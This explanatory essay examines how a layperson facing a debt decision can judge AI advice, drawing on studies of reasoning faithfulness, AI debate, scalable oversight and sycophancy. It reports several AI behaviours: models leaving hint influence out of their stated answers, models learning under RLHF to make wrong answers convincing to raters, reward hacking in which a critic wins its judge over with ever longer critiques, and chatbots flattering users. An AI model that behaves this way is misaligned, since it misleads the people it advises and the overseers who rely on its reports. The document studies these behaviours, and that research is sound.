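Understanding matters if an AI that lacks it is less likely to keep succeeding in new cases. A human adviser who knows why the rules exist may notice that Ana's jointly owned car makes her case unusual. An AI that has only learned which words usually go together might not, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, lists a lack of signs of failure as one problem with deferring to such systems. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, similarly argue that AI can't be an authority in medicine as long as medicine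 looks for causes and not only accurate correlations. Ana needs to know what effects insolvency would have on her life, and a system could predict very well which clients will succeed without knowing that.

If one of the charity's advisers will work with the AI, the charity should test the two together, as a hybrid expert. The pair might do better than either alone if the adviser catches the AI's mistakes, or worse if she overrules it when it is right.

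## Do explanations and debates between AIs help a layperson judge?

An adviser who works with the AI can question its reasons. Ana can ask for them too, but she knows far less about insolvency, so hearing them may not help her. She could also have a second AI argue for the other option and then decide which made the better case.

Goldman distinguished two ways an argument can justify a novice in believing its conclusion. In direct argumentative justification, the novice is justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they support the conclusion. In indirect argumentative justification, she can't assess the argument, but she infers from how the expert argues that the expert probably knows the subject, and therefore that the conclusion is probably true.

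Suppose the AI tells Ana she can't afford a plan because it costs 310 a month and she has 240 left after rent and food. She can check both figures, so her justification is direct. If the AI says she would keep her car because the law protects vehicles people need for work, she has to trust it about the rule and whether the rule covers a jointly owned car. Most of an expert's argument is usually like the second example, which is why Goldman thought novices would rarely get direct justification.

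Goldman's warning about smooth replies applies to indirect justification. He also cited Scott Brewer's point that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing one, as in lawsuits. Language models raise a similar problem because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers.

### Does the explanation show how the AI reached its answer?

If Ana wants to judge the AI's competence from its reasoning, the reasoning it shows her should be what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation that meets this condition "faithful", and they often test for this by planting a hint. They ask a model a question, then ask again with an added line saying that, for example, a Stanford professor favours a different answer. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should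 mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) compares models' answers with their "thinking", the working before an answer, which users often don't see. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93 per cent of its thinking and in none of its answers. Step-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale both acknowledged it in 97.8 per cent of their thinking, but in only about 3 and 5 per cent of their answers, respectively. Models also acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. So if Ana writes that her sister thinks she should choose the repayment plan, the AI might be influenced by this but explain its recommendation entirely in terms of her budget.

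*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that stated reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention the professor while checking an answer that the professor didn't influence, so finding the hint's wording doesn't prove that the hint had an effect. This seems right, and it means that the percentages measure disclosure better than they measure faithfulness. Poor disclosure is still a problem, because Ana would want to know if her sister's opinion had affected the recommendation.

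Unfaithful reasoning can still give Ana direct justification. If 240 is less than 310, she can't afford the plan, whatever made the AI say so. But her indirect justification is weaker, because she would be inferring the AI's skill from reasoning it may not have used.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

An explanation helps Ana tell good advice from bad only if it changes how she responds to right and wrong answers by different amounts. Let $r$ be the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, $a_R$ the share of right recommendations that she accepts, and $a_W$ the share of wrong ones that she accepts. With two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation leaves her with the right one, so the share of her choices that are right is

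$$A = r\,a_R + (1-r)(1-a_W)$$

If explanations raise her acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice by 10 percentage points, $A$ changes by $0.1\,(2r-1)$. She gains 8 points if the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, but only 1 point if it is right 55 per cent of the time, its accuracy for clients with changing incomes. She hasn't become better at spotting errors, and a line on the screen telling her to trust the AI more could have had the same effect.

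Experiments suggest that explanations often make people rely more on an AI, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. In this study, explanations had that effect, and they also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

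Links to sources had a better effect than explanations. They increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A novice can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one.

More persuasive explanations don't seem to help either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without clearly improving their decisions or the accuracy of their confidence. Fewer people did better than the AI with persuasive explanations than with a neutral explanation or the prediction alone.

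People may do better when they have to think before accepting an answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people were better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about an AI's answer, and other research in which people relied less on bad advice when checking was more worthwhile. Ana has six years of payments at stake, so she might check more carefully than a participant in an online study. The paper also notes that people tend to dislike tools that make them deliberate. A developer who wants good ratings therefore has a reason not to build such a tool for her.

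### When training rewards approval

A developer who trains a model on people's approval hopes that people approve of right answers. If people can't always tell which answers are right, the model can also get approval by making wrong answers look right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings. Nobody told the model to deceive anyone. The researchers compared how well people evaluated its answers before and after this training. Afterwards, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers as right had risen by 24 per cent on questions about long texts and by 18 per cent on programming problems.

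The models in that study are old, and the result doesn't show how strong the effect is in current products. The incentive remains wherever developers train on the approval of people who can't check the answers. This incentive also affects Goldman's indirect route, because a model that has learned what convinces people will show the signs of expertise whether or not it has any.

### Setting one AI against another

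In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a less informed judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. Each tries to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Advocates of debate hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Someone defending a false claim has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent only needs to find one flaw. Suppose the AI's case for insolvency contains ten statements, one of them false, and Ana has time to check only one. If she picks at random, she has a 10 per cent chance of finding the error. An opponent who knows the subject can tell her which statement to check.

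This hope could fail if the false statement is spread across a long argument and neither Ana nor the opponent can isolate it. Ana may also make a mistake when checking the right statement. Theoretical work on debate addresses some of these problems, but whether debate helps people judge better has to be tested with people.

### The first large tests

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the AIs could read. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which the researchers assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Researchers call this "consultancy".

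Human judges chose the right answer 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent with a single adviser and 88 per cent after a debate. People who had read the whole story would score about 89 per cent or more, so the debate gave judges most of the accuracy they would have gained by reading it.

With an AI as judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones. To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers generated several versions of each and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. This selection helped the wrong side more when no opponent replied. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people who question a single chatbot are in the position of a judge with one adviser, and Ana is usually in that position.

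The judges in this experiment had an advantage that Ana would often lack. A separate program checked whether each quotation came from the story, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a check, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct. The judges had also practiced, and the researchers had kept only 21 of the original 30 judges.

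*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and science, with AIs as judges. Debate again made judges more accurate than a single adviser did. But judges did clearly better with debate than alone only on tasks where the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, and even there the weakest judge didn't benefit. Giving the judge the text worked better than debate. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, two of the four judges did worse with debate than alone, and the other two gained a little or nothing.

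So part of the 28-point gain on the story questions probably came from learning what the story said. The AIs can similarly quote insolvency rules that Ana hasn't read, but weighing those rules against her circumstances takes skill that quotations may not supply.

### People with mistaken beliefs

Ana already has opinions about debt, and some of them may be wrong. Two newer studies tested people in this position.

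In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used unfamiliar topics in science and technology and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. The table shows the share of judgments that were right.

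| Study | Single adviser: before | After | Debate: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser didn't. Still, 57.6 per cent is only a little better than guessing between the two statements. In the COVID study, debate also made people's confidence more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 for people who had a single adviser (lower is better). Someone who said "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the people with one adviser did.

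In the study by Carro and colleagues, too, people who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Of the judges who had read a debate on the topic, 61.3 per cent were right, compared with 74 per cent of those who were at least 75 per cent confident. If Ana is still in doubt after hearing both sides, she could take that as a reason to wait for a human adviser.

### How bad is a single adviser?

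These comparisons are unfair to single advisers in one respect. The researchers made the advisers argue for the wrong answer about half the time, and hardly anyone would choose to consult an AI that unreliable.

Rahman and colleagues give enough detail to estimate what a better adviser would do. When the adviser argued for the right answer, about 84 per cent of people's final judgments were right, compared with 37 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right a share $r$ of the time, their accuracy would be

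$$0.84\,r + 0.37\,(1-r)$$

When $r$ is about 0.70, this equals the 70.1 per cent that people reached after a debate. If the adviser were right 90 per cent of the time, people would be right 79 per cent of the time, which is better than with debate but worse than if they accepted everything the adviser said. If the adviser were right 55 per cent of the time, people would be right only 63 per cent of the time, and debate would be better.

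The estimate may be too favorable to the single adviser, because an AI's own mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, where people are also less likely to notice them. Consistent with this, Kenton and colleagues found that their AI judges were less accurate when a single adviser had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the researchers had assigned it a wrong answer.

They also tested a debate in which one AI chose its side and the other had to oppose it. Judges were much better at noticing when the first AI was wrong than when they heard it alone, but somewhat worse at recognizing when it was right. Hearing an opposing case can therefore lead Ana to reject good advice.

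### Where the advantage of debate disappears

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict when debate helps. One AI proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, another said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker AI judged the answer. The second AI's criticism helped in three of five model combinations and had no measurable effect in the other two.

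In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge treated its criticisms as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful ones, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and the judges weren't human. But a person who reads two confident arguments and only notes that the AIs disagree seems to be making the same mistake of summarising the arguments instead of checking them.

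Elasky and colleagues found that one independent criticism gave most of the benefit and that further replies added almost nothing. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Ana therefore probably doesn't need a long exchange. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the strongest alternative to debate was to have two advisers argue separately for opposite answers. Ana could set this up with two browser tabs.

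The study by Carro and colleagues gives the charity little reason to have an AI judge the debate for her. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 and that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Claude Sonnet 4's drop wasn't quite statistically significant.

Developers could also use debate during training, to stop a model from learning to fool its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as judge. When the model argued alone, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of right answers fell, which is consistent with the 2024 study of human ratings. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic challenged each solution. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and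 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent when a program marked the answers.

In early experiments, the critic also learned to fool the judge by writing longer and longer criticisms. It won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved this but left the critic less room to explain a real fault. Length also swayed people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, so if Ana compares two cases, she should ask for both to be short and the same length.

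### What Ana gains by asking

Asking for reasons is most useful for the parts of the argument about Ana's own life, because she is the expert on it. If the explanation mentions a bank loan and two credit cards but not her sister, she can see that something is missing. If it assumes that she owns the car alone, she can correct it. She shouldn't become more confident just because the rest of the explanation sounds sensible.

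She gains more from a source she can open, such as the official guidance on keeping a car. She needs to read it, because AI systems sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the claim. If, according to the guidance, the protection covers only vehicles below a certain value, she can look up what hers is worth. She can then check a claim she previously had to take on trust, which gives her some of the direct justification that Goldman thought was hard for novices to get.

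Whether she should ask for the opposing case depends on how often the AI is wrong about people like her. Suppose that hearing only the recommendation, Ana would accept 90 per cent of right advice and 80 per cent of wrong advice, and that after hearing the other side she would accept 80 per cent of right advice and 40 per cent of wrong advice. Using the earlier formula, her accuracy changes by

$$-0.1\,r + 0.4\,(1-r)$$

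which is positive if the AI is right less than 80 per cent of the time. At 55 per cent, she gains 12.5 points. A salaried client, for whom the AI is right 97 per cent of the time, loses 8.5 points. If accepting wrong advice did four times as much harm as refusing right advice, the opposing case would be worth hearing up to an accuracy of about 94 per cent. These acceptance rates are invented, but the charity could measure real ones by showing volunteers old cases with and without an opposing argument.

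How Ana words the request may also matter, because an AI told to argue against insolvency will do so even if insolvency is clearly right for her. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was free to agree. In the combinations where the critic helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. So it may be better for Ana to ask a second AI, preferably a different model, what, if anything, is wrong with the recommendation.

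## How could an AI be shown to judge a person's own reasons well?

A second AI might notice that the recommendation leaves out Ana's sister's loan. It would struggle to show that the recommendation gives the loan too little weight, because that depends on how much Ana's promise to her sister matters compared with everything else Ana wants.

To advise her on the whole choice, an AI has to get the facts right, know what she cares about, and give each concern the weight it should have for her. Suppose she cares about repaying her sister, keeping her car and getting out of debt soon, and the AI scores each option from 0 to 1 on how well it serves each concern. The last two columns show two sets of weights the AI might use.

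| Concern | Plan | Insolvency | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying her sister | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Keeping the car | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Being free of debt soon | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The plan scores 0.59 to insolvency's 0.52 with weights A, but 0.545 to 0.60 with weights B. The AI estimates Ana's chance of completing the plan at 0.65. With weights A, it would have to be overestimating that chance by at least 17.5 percentage points for the mistake to change the recommendation, whereas moving a tenth of the weight from her sister to speed is enough to reverse it.

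The charity can check the scores by following past clients. Ana can check the list of concerns, if she is willing to mention all of them. But an AI could pass both checks and still use the wrong weights, because what happened to past clients doesn't show how much a promise to a sister should count.

### Why Ana's approval isn't enough

Even if Ana is the expert on her own life, her saying that the advice suits her doesn't show that the AI judged her reasons well, because an adviser can also win her approval by agreeing with her. AI systems commonly tell users what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy.

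HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng at Stanford, that compared 11 AI models with people answering the same requests for advice. The models sided with the user 49 per cent more often than people did. One user asked whether it was wrong to hang bags of rubbish from a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

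The researchers also had about 2,400 people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic one trusted it more, became surer they were in the right, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. An earlier version of the study with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found larger effects when people imagined a conflict (their ratings of their own rightness rose by 2.04 points) than when they discussed one of their own (1.04 points). Asking the AI for a drier tone probably wouldn't help Ana. The researchers made the delivery more neutral without changing the content, and it made no difference, according to Associated Press' *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

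A more objective adviser may even get worse ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people used an ordinary AI, an AI with an objective manner, or one of two sycophantic versions. They were less satisfied with the objective AI than with any of the others and felt it showed them less respect. Their ratings of the ordinary AI did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic ones, so the charity could not have used ratings to tell which of these was flattering its clients.

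Client satisfaction can be evidence against an AI adviser. Suppose 80 per cent of clients are satisfied with an AI that weighs their concerns well, and 90 per cent with one that flatters them. Learning that a client is satisfied then slightly lowers the odds that a charity has the AI that weighs concerns well, multiplying them by 0.80/0.90.

Ana may not be able to feel the difference, even over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal topics with a sycophantic AI became nearly as inclined to seek advice from AI as from close friends and family. The effect was small, at 0.37 points on a 7-point scale compared with a neutral AI. Feeling understood seemed to account for more than half of the effect, while growing more certain did not explain it. A person's feeling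 that an AI understands them is therefore a doubtful test of whether the AI is right about what they care about.

Warning Ana may not protect her either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to an AI about real conflicts. A label saying that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust the AI less, but did not reliably reduce its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. So Ana might sincerely tell the charity that she discounted the AI's encouragement, and still have followed it.

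### Finding a moral expert

If Ana's approval can't show that the AI weighs her concerns well, perhaps an expert's approval could. But part of her question is moral, since she has to decide how much a promise she made binds her, and it is unclear how anyone would identify an expert on that.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath wrote in 2008 that experts are easiest to find where there is an independent check on who gets things right that people don't seriously dispute. She says we have no such check for moral expertise, in a passage quoted in Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Everyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether there is an eclipse, but no later event will show everyone whether Ana should have put her sister first.

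Lasting disagreement makes this worse. If ethicists split evenly on a yes-or-no question, at most half of them are right, so the average ethicist is no more reliable on it than a coin flip. Some may be much better than the rest, but as Lackey points out, people who disagree about such questions often disagree just as much about who the experts are. For example, someone who thinks promises to family come first will tend to choose advisers who agree.

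People who disagree about the answer to a question can still agree about what bears on it. Lackey takes up Goldman's distinction between the primary questions of a field and secondary questions about the existing arguments. People who disagree about abortion mostly accept that the rights of the mother and the status of the fetus are central issues. So the charity could ask advisers with different outlooks to list what a client in Ana's position should consider, and check whether the AI raises the same points. This would be a fair test of whether the AI overlooks things, but it wouldn't show whether the AI gives each point the right weight.

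### What high ratings measure

In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, people judged advice from GPT-4o to be more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the professional ethicist who writes a *New York Times* advice column (cited in Queloz 2025, *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*).

Favorable ratings of an AI's moral advice show that the advice reads well and that people would probably accept it. They could also rule out that ordinary people find the advice monstrous. But the raters had no independent way to check the advice, so they were judging experts without being able to tell who was right.

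Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, give a reason to think that people's ratings of advice depend heavily on its conclusion. They showed 189 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. GPT-4o wrote advice of the same length for each side. People who read the unselfish advice rated its quality at 78.9 out of 100, and those who read the selfish advice rated it at 39.2. The unselfish advice may have been better, but the same model wrote both, so using these ratings to measure its moral skill would give two very different results.

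The ratings also predicted people's behaviour poorly. In a second experiment, 490 people first put questions to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. People rated the useless version 71 points lower on a 100-point scale. Both versions then gave identical advice about a dilemma, and it changed people's minds just as much when it came from the useless version.

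That might be sensible if they were judging the reasons and ignoring the source. But in a third experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each answer that seems good enough. If Ana does the same, she may still defer to an adviser with a record of terrible moral advice.

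### Do truths about value fit together?

Nobody can directly score how well an AI weighs a person's reasons, so it matters a great deal whether its success on factual questions is evidence that it weighs them well. Queloz argues that this success is much weaker evidence than one might expect.

Factual truths support one another. Queloz illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a noughts-and-crosses grid with a single x in it. If someone deletes "the x is not in the third column" from a full description of the grid, a reader can work it out from the remaining statements. An AI could in principle use such connections to fill gaps in what it has learned and to notice mistakes, because a false statement will eventually conflict with true ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has cited this "relatively simple web of truth" as a reason for optimism about language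 models.

Queloz doubts that truths about value form such a web. The argument relies on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, which often conflict and which no common measure ranks (the incommensurability that also worried Placani). On this view, it can be true both that Ana ought to keep her promise and that she ought to get free of her debts quickly, even if she can't do both. If two claims about geography contradict each other, one of them is wrong, but a contradiction between these two may only mean that Ana is in a difficult position. The claim she acts against is still true, and it may leave her with regret, or with a reason to pay her sister something once the insolvency is over.

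If that is right, an AI can't as easily infer the truths about value it is missing from the ones it has. Making its views consistent could even make them worse. For example, if an AI resolved the conflict by deciding that promises to relatives don't really count, its view of Ana's situation would be more consistent but less accurate.

Queloz adds that even an AI that reliably identified which considerations Ana finds relevant wouldn't settle which is most important to her now. A system called Kaleido lists the values that bear on a situation and gives each a relevance score. But its training data came from GPT-4, so the score is closer to how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value than to how much the value matters to anyone. A better system might predict Ana's judgments of relevance, but she would still have to decide whether to act on them.

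This last point seems right about who has to decide, but it doesn't show that the AI's advice would be bad. Queloz accepts that such a system can usefully remind people of things they hadn't considered. The argument about gaps also depends on pluralism, which a utilitarian would reject, and it applies to human advisers too. Like the AI, the charity's staff can't deduce the weight of Ana's promise from other moral truths. But the argument does undermine the inference from "it is right about insolvency law 97 per cent of the time" to "it is probably right about her sister".

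### Borrowing methods from questions with answers

The writer known as Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought. People seem to know many things that nobody can verify, such as that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. Evolution didn't select people for knowing this, but it gave them a general ability to reason, which turned out to work on such questions too.

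The essay describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman for doing something similar on purpose. Developers would train several very capable AIs to reason in different ways. One might put more weight on intuitions about particular cases, and another on simple theories. The developers would then test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and put the uncheckable questions to whichever did best.

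The essay raises the obvious objection that good reasoning may differ between the two areas. Careful reasoning may only make someone's beliefs more coherent, so a person who starts with the wrong moral intuitions would end up consistently wrong. Bentham's Bulldog replies that training might also produce more accurate intuitions, free of some human biases, and that if this method can't assure us of the answers, it is hard to see what could.

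The second part of the reply isn't very reassuring, since the best available method may still be poor. A reader commenting on the Forethought page objected that we don't have to rely only on extrapolating from checkable questions, because we can also ask whether an AI's basic principles are plausible in themselves. Someone replied that we could also test the AIs on uncheckable questions where we are confident of the answer. The reader answered that this leaves open how we decide which answers to mark as right.

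The objection matters in Ana's case. Two advisers could forecast equally well whether clients will complete their plans, even if one treats a promise to a sister as a strong reason and the other treats the sister as one more creditor. A forecasting test couldn't distinguish them, because this difference doesn't affect their forecasts. Adding clear moral cases to the test would help a little. Almost everyone agrees that Ana shouldn't hide her sister's loan from the court, so an adviser that recommended hiding it would fail. But both advisers could get every clear case right and still disagree about how much Ana's promise to her sister should count.

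The proposal is more convincing as a way to reject advisers. An AI that ignores inconvenient evidence when forecasting will probably also ignore it when weighing Ana's concerns. The essay is mainly about general moral questions, and it gives maybe a 60 per cent chance that AIs could in principle find the right answers to them. How much this promise matters to Ana is a different kind of question, and the best evidence about it comes from her.

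### Tests that use Ana's own judgment

The charity could have the AI predict whether each client will be glad of her choice a year later. Suppose 85 of 100 clients are glad. A system that predicted "glad" for everybody would score 85 per cent without using any information about the clients, so the charity should count how many of the other 15 the AI identified, and how many of the 85 it wrongly predicted would not be glad.

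It should also keep the predictions sealed. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, warns that people may accept false claims about themselves from a machine that seems to know them, and that the claims can then come true. If the AI tells Ana that she puts family first, she may start to do so, and be glad a year later that she chose the plan. Even her considered endorsement is limited evidence. Lackey notes that beliefs are more likely to survive careful reflection in more insular communities, including cults. Someone who thinks through her debts mainly with one chatbot may be in a similar position.

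A quicker test is to reword the cases. The charity could submit 50 cases twice, once with the client hoping for a plan and once with her hoping for insolvency. If the AI recommended a plan in 40 of the first set and 15 of the second, the client's hope changed the recommendation in at least 25 cases. This looks like sycophancy, though some of the changes may be legitimate, because a client's hopes are evidence of what she cares about. It would be better to vary a belief that can't be a reason, such as "I'm sure the court will let me pay my sister first", and see whether the AI accepts it.

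An adviser that recommended insolvency to everyone would give the same answer under every rewording, so the charity would also have to change a fact that should matter. If the sister forgives the loan, for example, the case for the plan should get weaker. A bad adviser could still pass this test by adjusting its assessment in the right direction but by far too little.

The charity could also check whether the AI tells clients things they don't want to hear. A flattering AI would fail, at least until its developer trained it to be blunt. But an AI that contradicted everyone would pass, so the charity has to count how often the AI misleads clients who were right as well as how often it corrects clients who were mistaken. To do that, it needs to know which clients were mistaken. It can find this out when the question is about the court's rules, but not when the question is whether Ana is being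 too loyal to her sister. The results may not last, either, since an update can make a system more flattering, as one did to GPT-4o in 2025.

### Reasoning together

Lang proposes judging an AI personal adviser partly by how it responds when the user changes her mind. The system Lang imagines keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer. Sooner or later she will reject what it says about her. Suppose Ana told the AI in January that repaying her sister mattered most, and in March, after weeks of living on very little, she says it doesn't. The AI may have misunderstood her in January, her values may have changed, or she may still hold them but be too worn out to live up to them.

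Lang calls the difficulty of telling these apart the Anchoring Problem. An AI that holds her to what she said in January may tie her to values she no longer has, but one that accepts whatever she says now will endorse every passing weakness. Lang's answer is "co-reasoning", in which the AI and the user owe each other reasons. The AI might ask what has changed since January, and whether she has felt like this before and later been glad that she kept going. A sudden reversal needs more explanation than a small change with an obvious cause, and if the answer stays unclear, the AI should not change its picture of her. Either way, she makes the decision, so Lang thinks Queloz's objection succeeds only against advisers that dictate to people.

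This is a sensible description of what a good friend does, but it is an argument about design, and Lang reports no experiment showing that people choose better this way. A bad adviser could also imitate it. If creditors had paid for the AI, it could ask Ana six thoughtful questions about her promise and none about her car, and she would settle on the repayment plan feeling that she had reasoned her way to it herself. Anyone reading the transcript would think it showed co-reasoning unless they knew which questions were missing.

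The charity can avoid part of the problem by having the AI explain what the choice depends on instead of recommending an option. The AI could tell Ana that the plan is better if repaying her sister matters more to her than being free of debt several years earlier, and that insolvency is better if it doesn't. The charity can check the facts behind that statement against its files, and Ana can decide which matters more to her. She may find that harder than following a recommendation, but she can notice if the statement leaves out something she cares about. She couldn't see whether a recommendation had given the wrong weight to one of her reasons.

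## Should the person still overrule the AI in single cases?

Suppose the AI correctly answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions about the insolvency rules for clients like Ana, who gets 70 per cent right on her own. It tells her that she would keep her car in insolvency, and she disagrees. Over many such questions she would do much better with the AI than without it, but she still has to decide whether to believe it about the car.

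Raz's condition compares ways of deciding, so the result depends on how she uses the AI. She could always follow it, follow it except in certain cases, or weigh its answer together with her own view, and these policies can have very different success rates. If the charity has only scored the AI's answers, the 90 per cent figure applies to a client who follows every one of them.

### The argument for never overruling

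Pre-emption means replacing one's own reasons on a question with a source's verdict, instead of adding the verdict to them. Raz thought that the directives of a legitimate authority work this way, and later said the same of expert advice. McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014) quotes Raz as saying that unless he lets the advice pre-empt his own assessment of the evidence, "I do not benefit from it". Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extended pre-emption to belief in general.

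Both rely on what philosophers call the track-record argument. Raz imagines making up his own mind first and then giving the authority's view some extra weight, perhaps 20 per cent. He makes mistakes as often as the authority does when the extra weight leads him to adopt its view, and more often when he still disagrees. He would therefore do best to drop his own view altogether.

If Ana's errors are independent of the AI's, the two will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. If she follows the AI on all 34, she gets 90 of the 100 questions right. If she follows her own view on a random half of them, she gets 80 right, because she is replacing the AI's judgment with her own less accurate one.

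McMyler doubts that reasons for belief can pre-empt one another in Raz's sense. Ordinary reasons outweigh each other, while Raz's pre-emptive reasons are "second-order" reasons, which exclude other reasons. Ana could refuse to *act* on her own view of the car, but it is harder to see how her evidence could stop being evidence because the AI has given an answer. This may not matter much in practice, since she can follow a rule of acting on the AI's answers while suspecting that one of them is wrong.

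### When Ana knows something more

The track-record argument assumes that Ana has no other information about who is right. Quigley objects that people often have such information, and that it makes them confident in some disagreements and not in others.

Suppose 20 of the 100 questions depend mainly on facts about Ana's household, and she answers 98 per cent of those correctly and 63 per cent of the rest. Her overall accuracy is still 70 per cent. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds, she should answer the household questions herself and follow the AI on the others. She would then be right 91.6 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if she always followed the AI.

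Quigley suggests that someone who worries about her own bias could set a threshold, for example by disobeying an authority only when she is more than 75 per cent confident that it is wrong, rather than 51 per cent. The right threshold would depend on the stakes and on how well she knows her own limits.

A defender of pre-emption can reply that the AI was never the better judge of the household questions, so Raz's condition didn't hold for them. That seems right, but the two sides would then differ little in practice. Both would have Ana use her own judgment where it is more reliable, and on either view she needs some way to recognise those questions. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* partly defends pre-emption and likewise allows rational disagreement in a limited range of cases.

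The main alternative to pre-emption is the total evidence view, on which Ana should weigh the AI's verdict together with her own reasons. She then has to avoid counting the same reason twice. Suppose she tells the AI that her income changes from week to week, and it takes this into account when it gives a repayment plan an 80 per cent chance of failing. She shouldn't raise that to 90 per cent because her income varies.

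### What overruling does to accuracy

If the AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, Ana gains a correct answer each time she overrules one of its 10 wrong answers and loses one each time she overrules one of its 90 right answers.

| | Answers overruled | AI was right | AI was wrong | Ana's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Overrules often | 15 | 10 | 5 | 85% |
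| Overrules selectively | 10 | 3 | 7 | 94% |

Overruling the AI helps Ana only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks. Some ability to tell its errors from its right answers may not be enough. If she overrules often, she catches half of the AI's ten errors and rejects only 11 per cent of its right answers. But the AI has nine times as many right answers as errors, so she loses about ten right answers to correct five errors and ends up worse off.

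If $h$ is the share of the AI's wrong answers that she overrules, $f$ the share of its right answers that she overrules, and $r$ the AI's accuracy, she gains only if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{r}{1-r}$$

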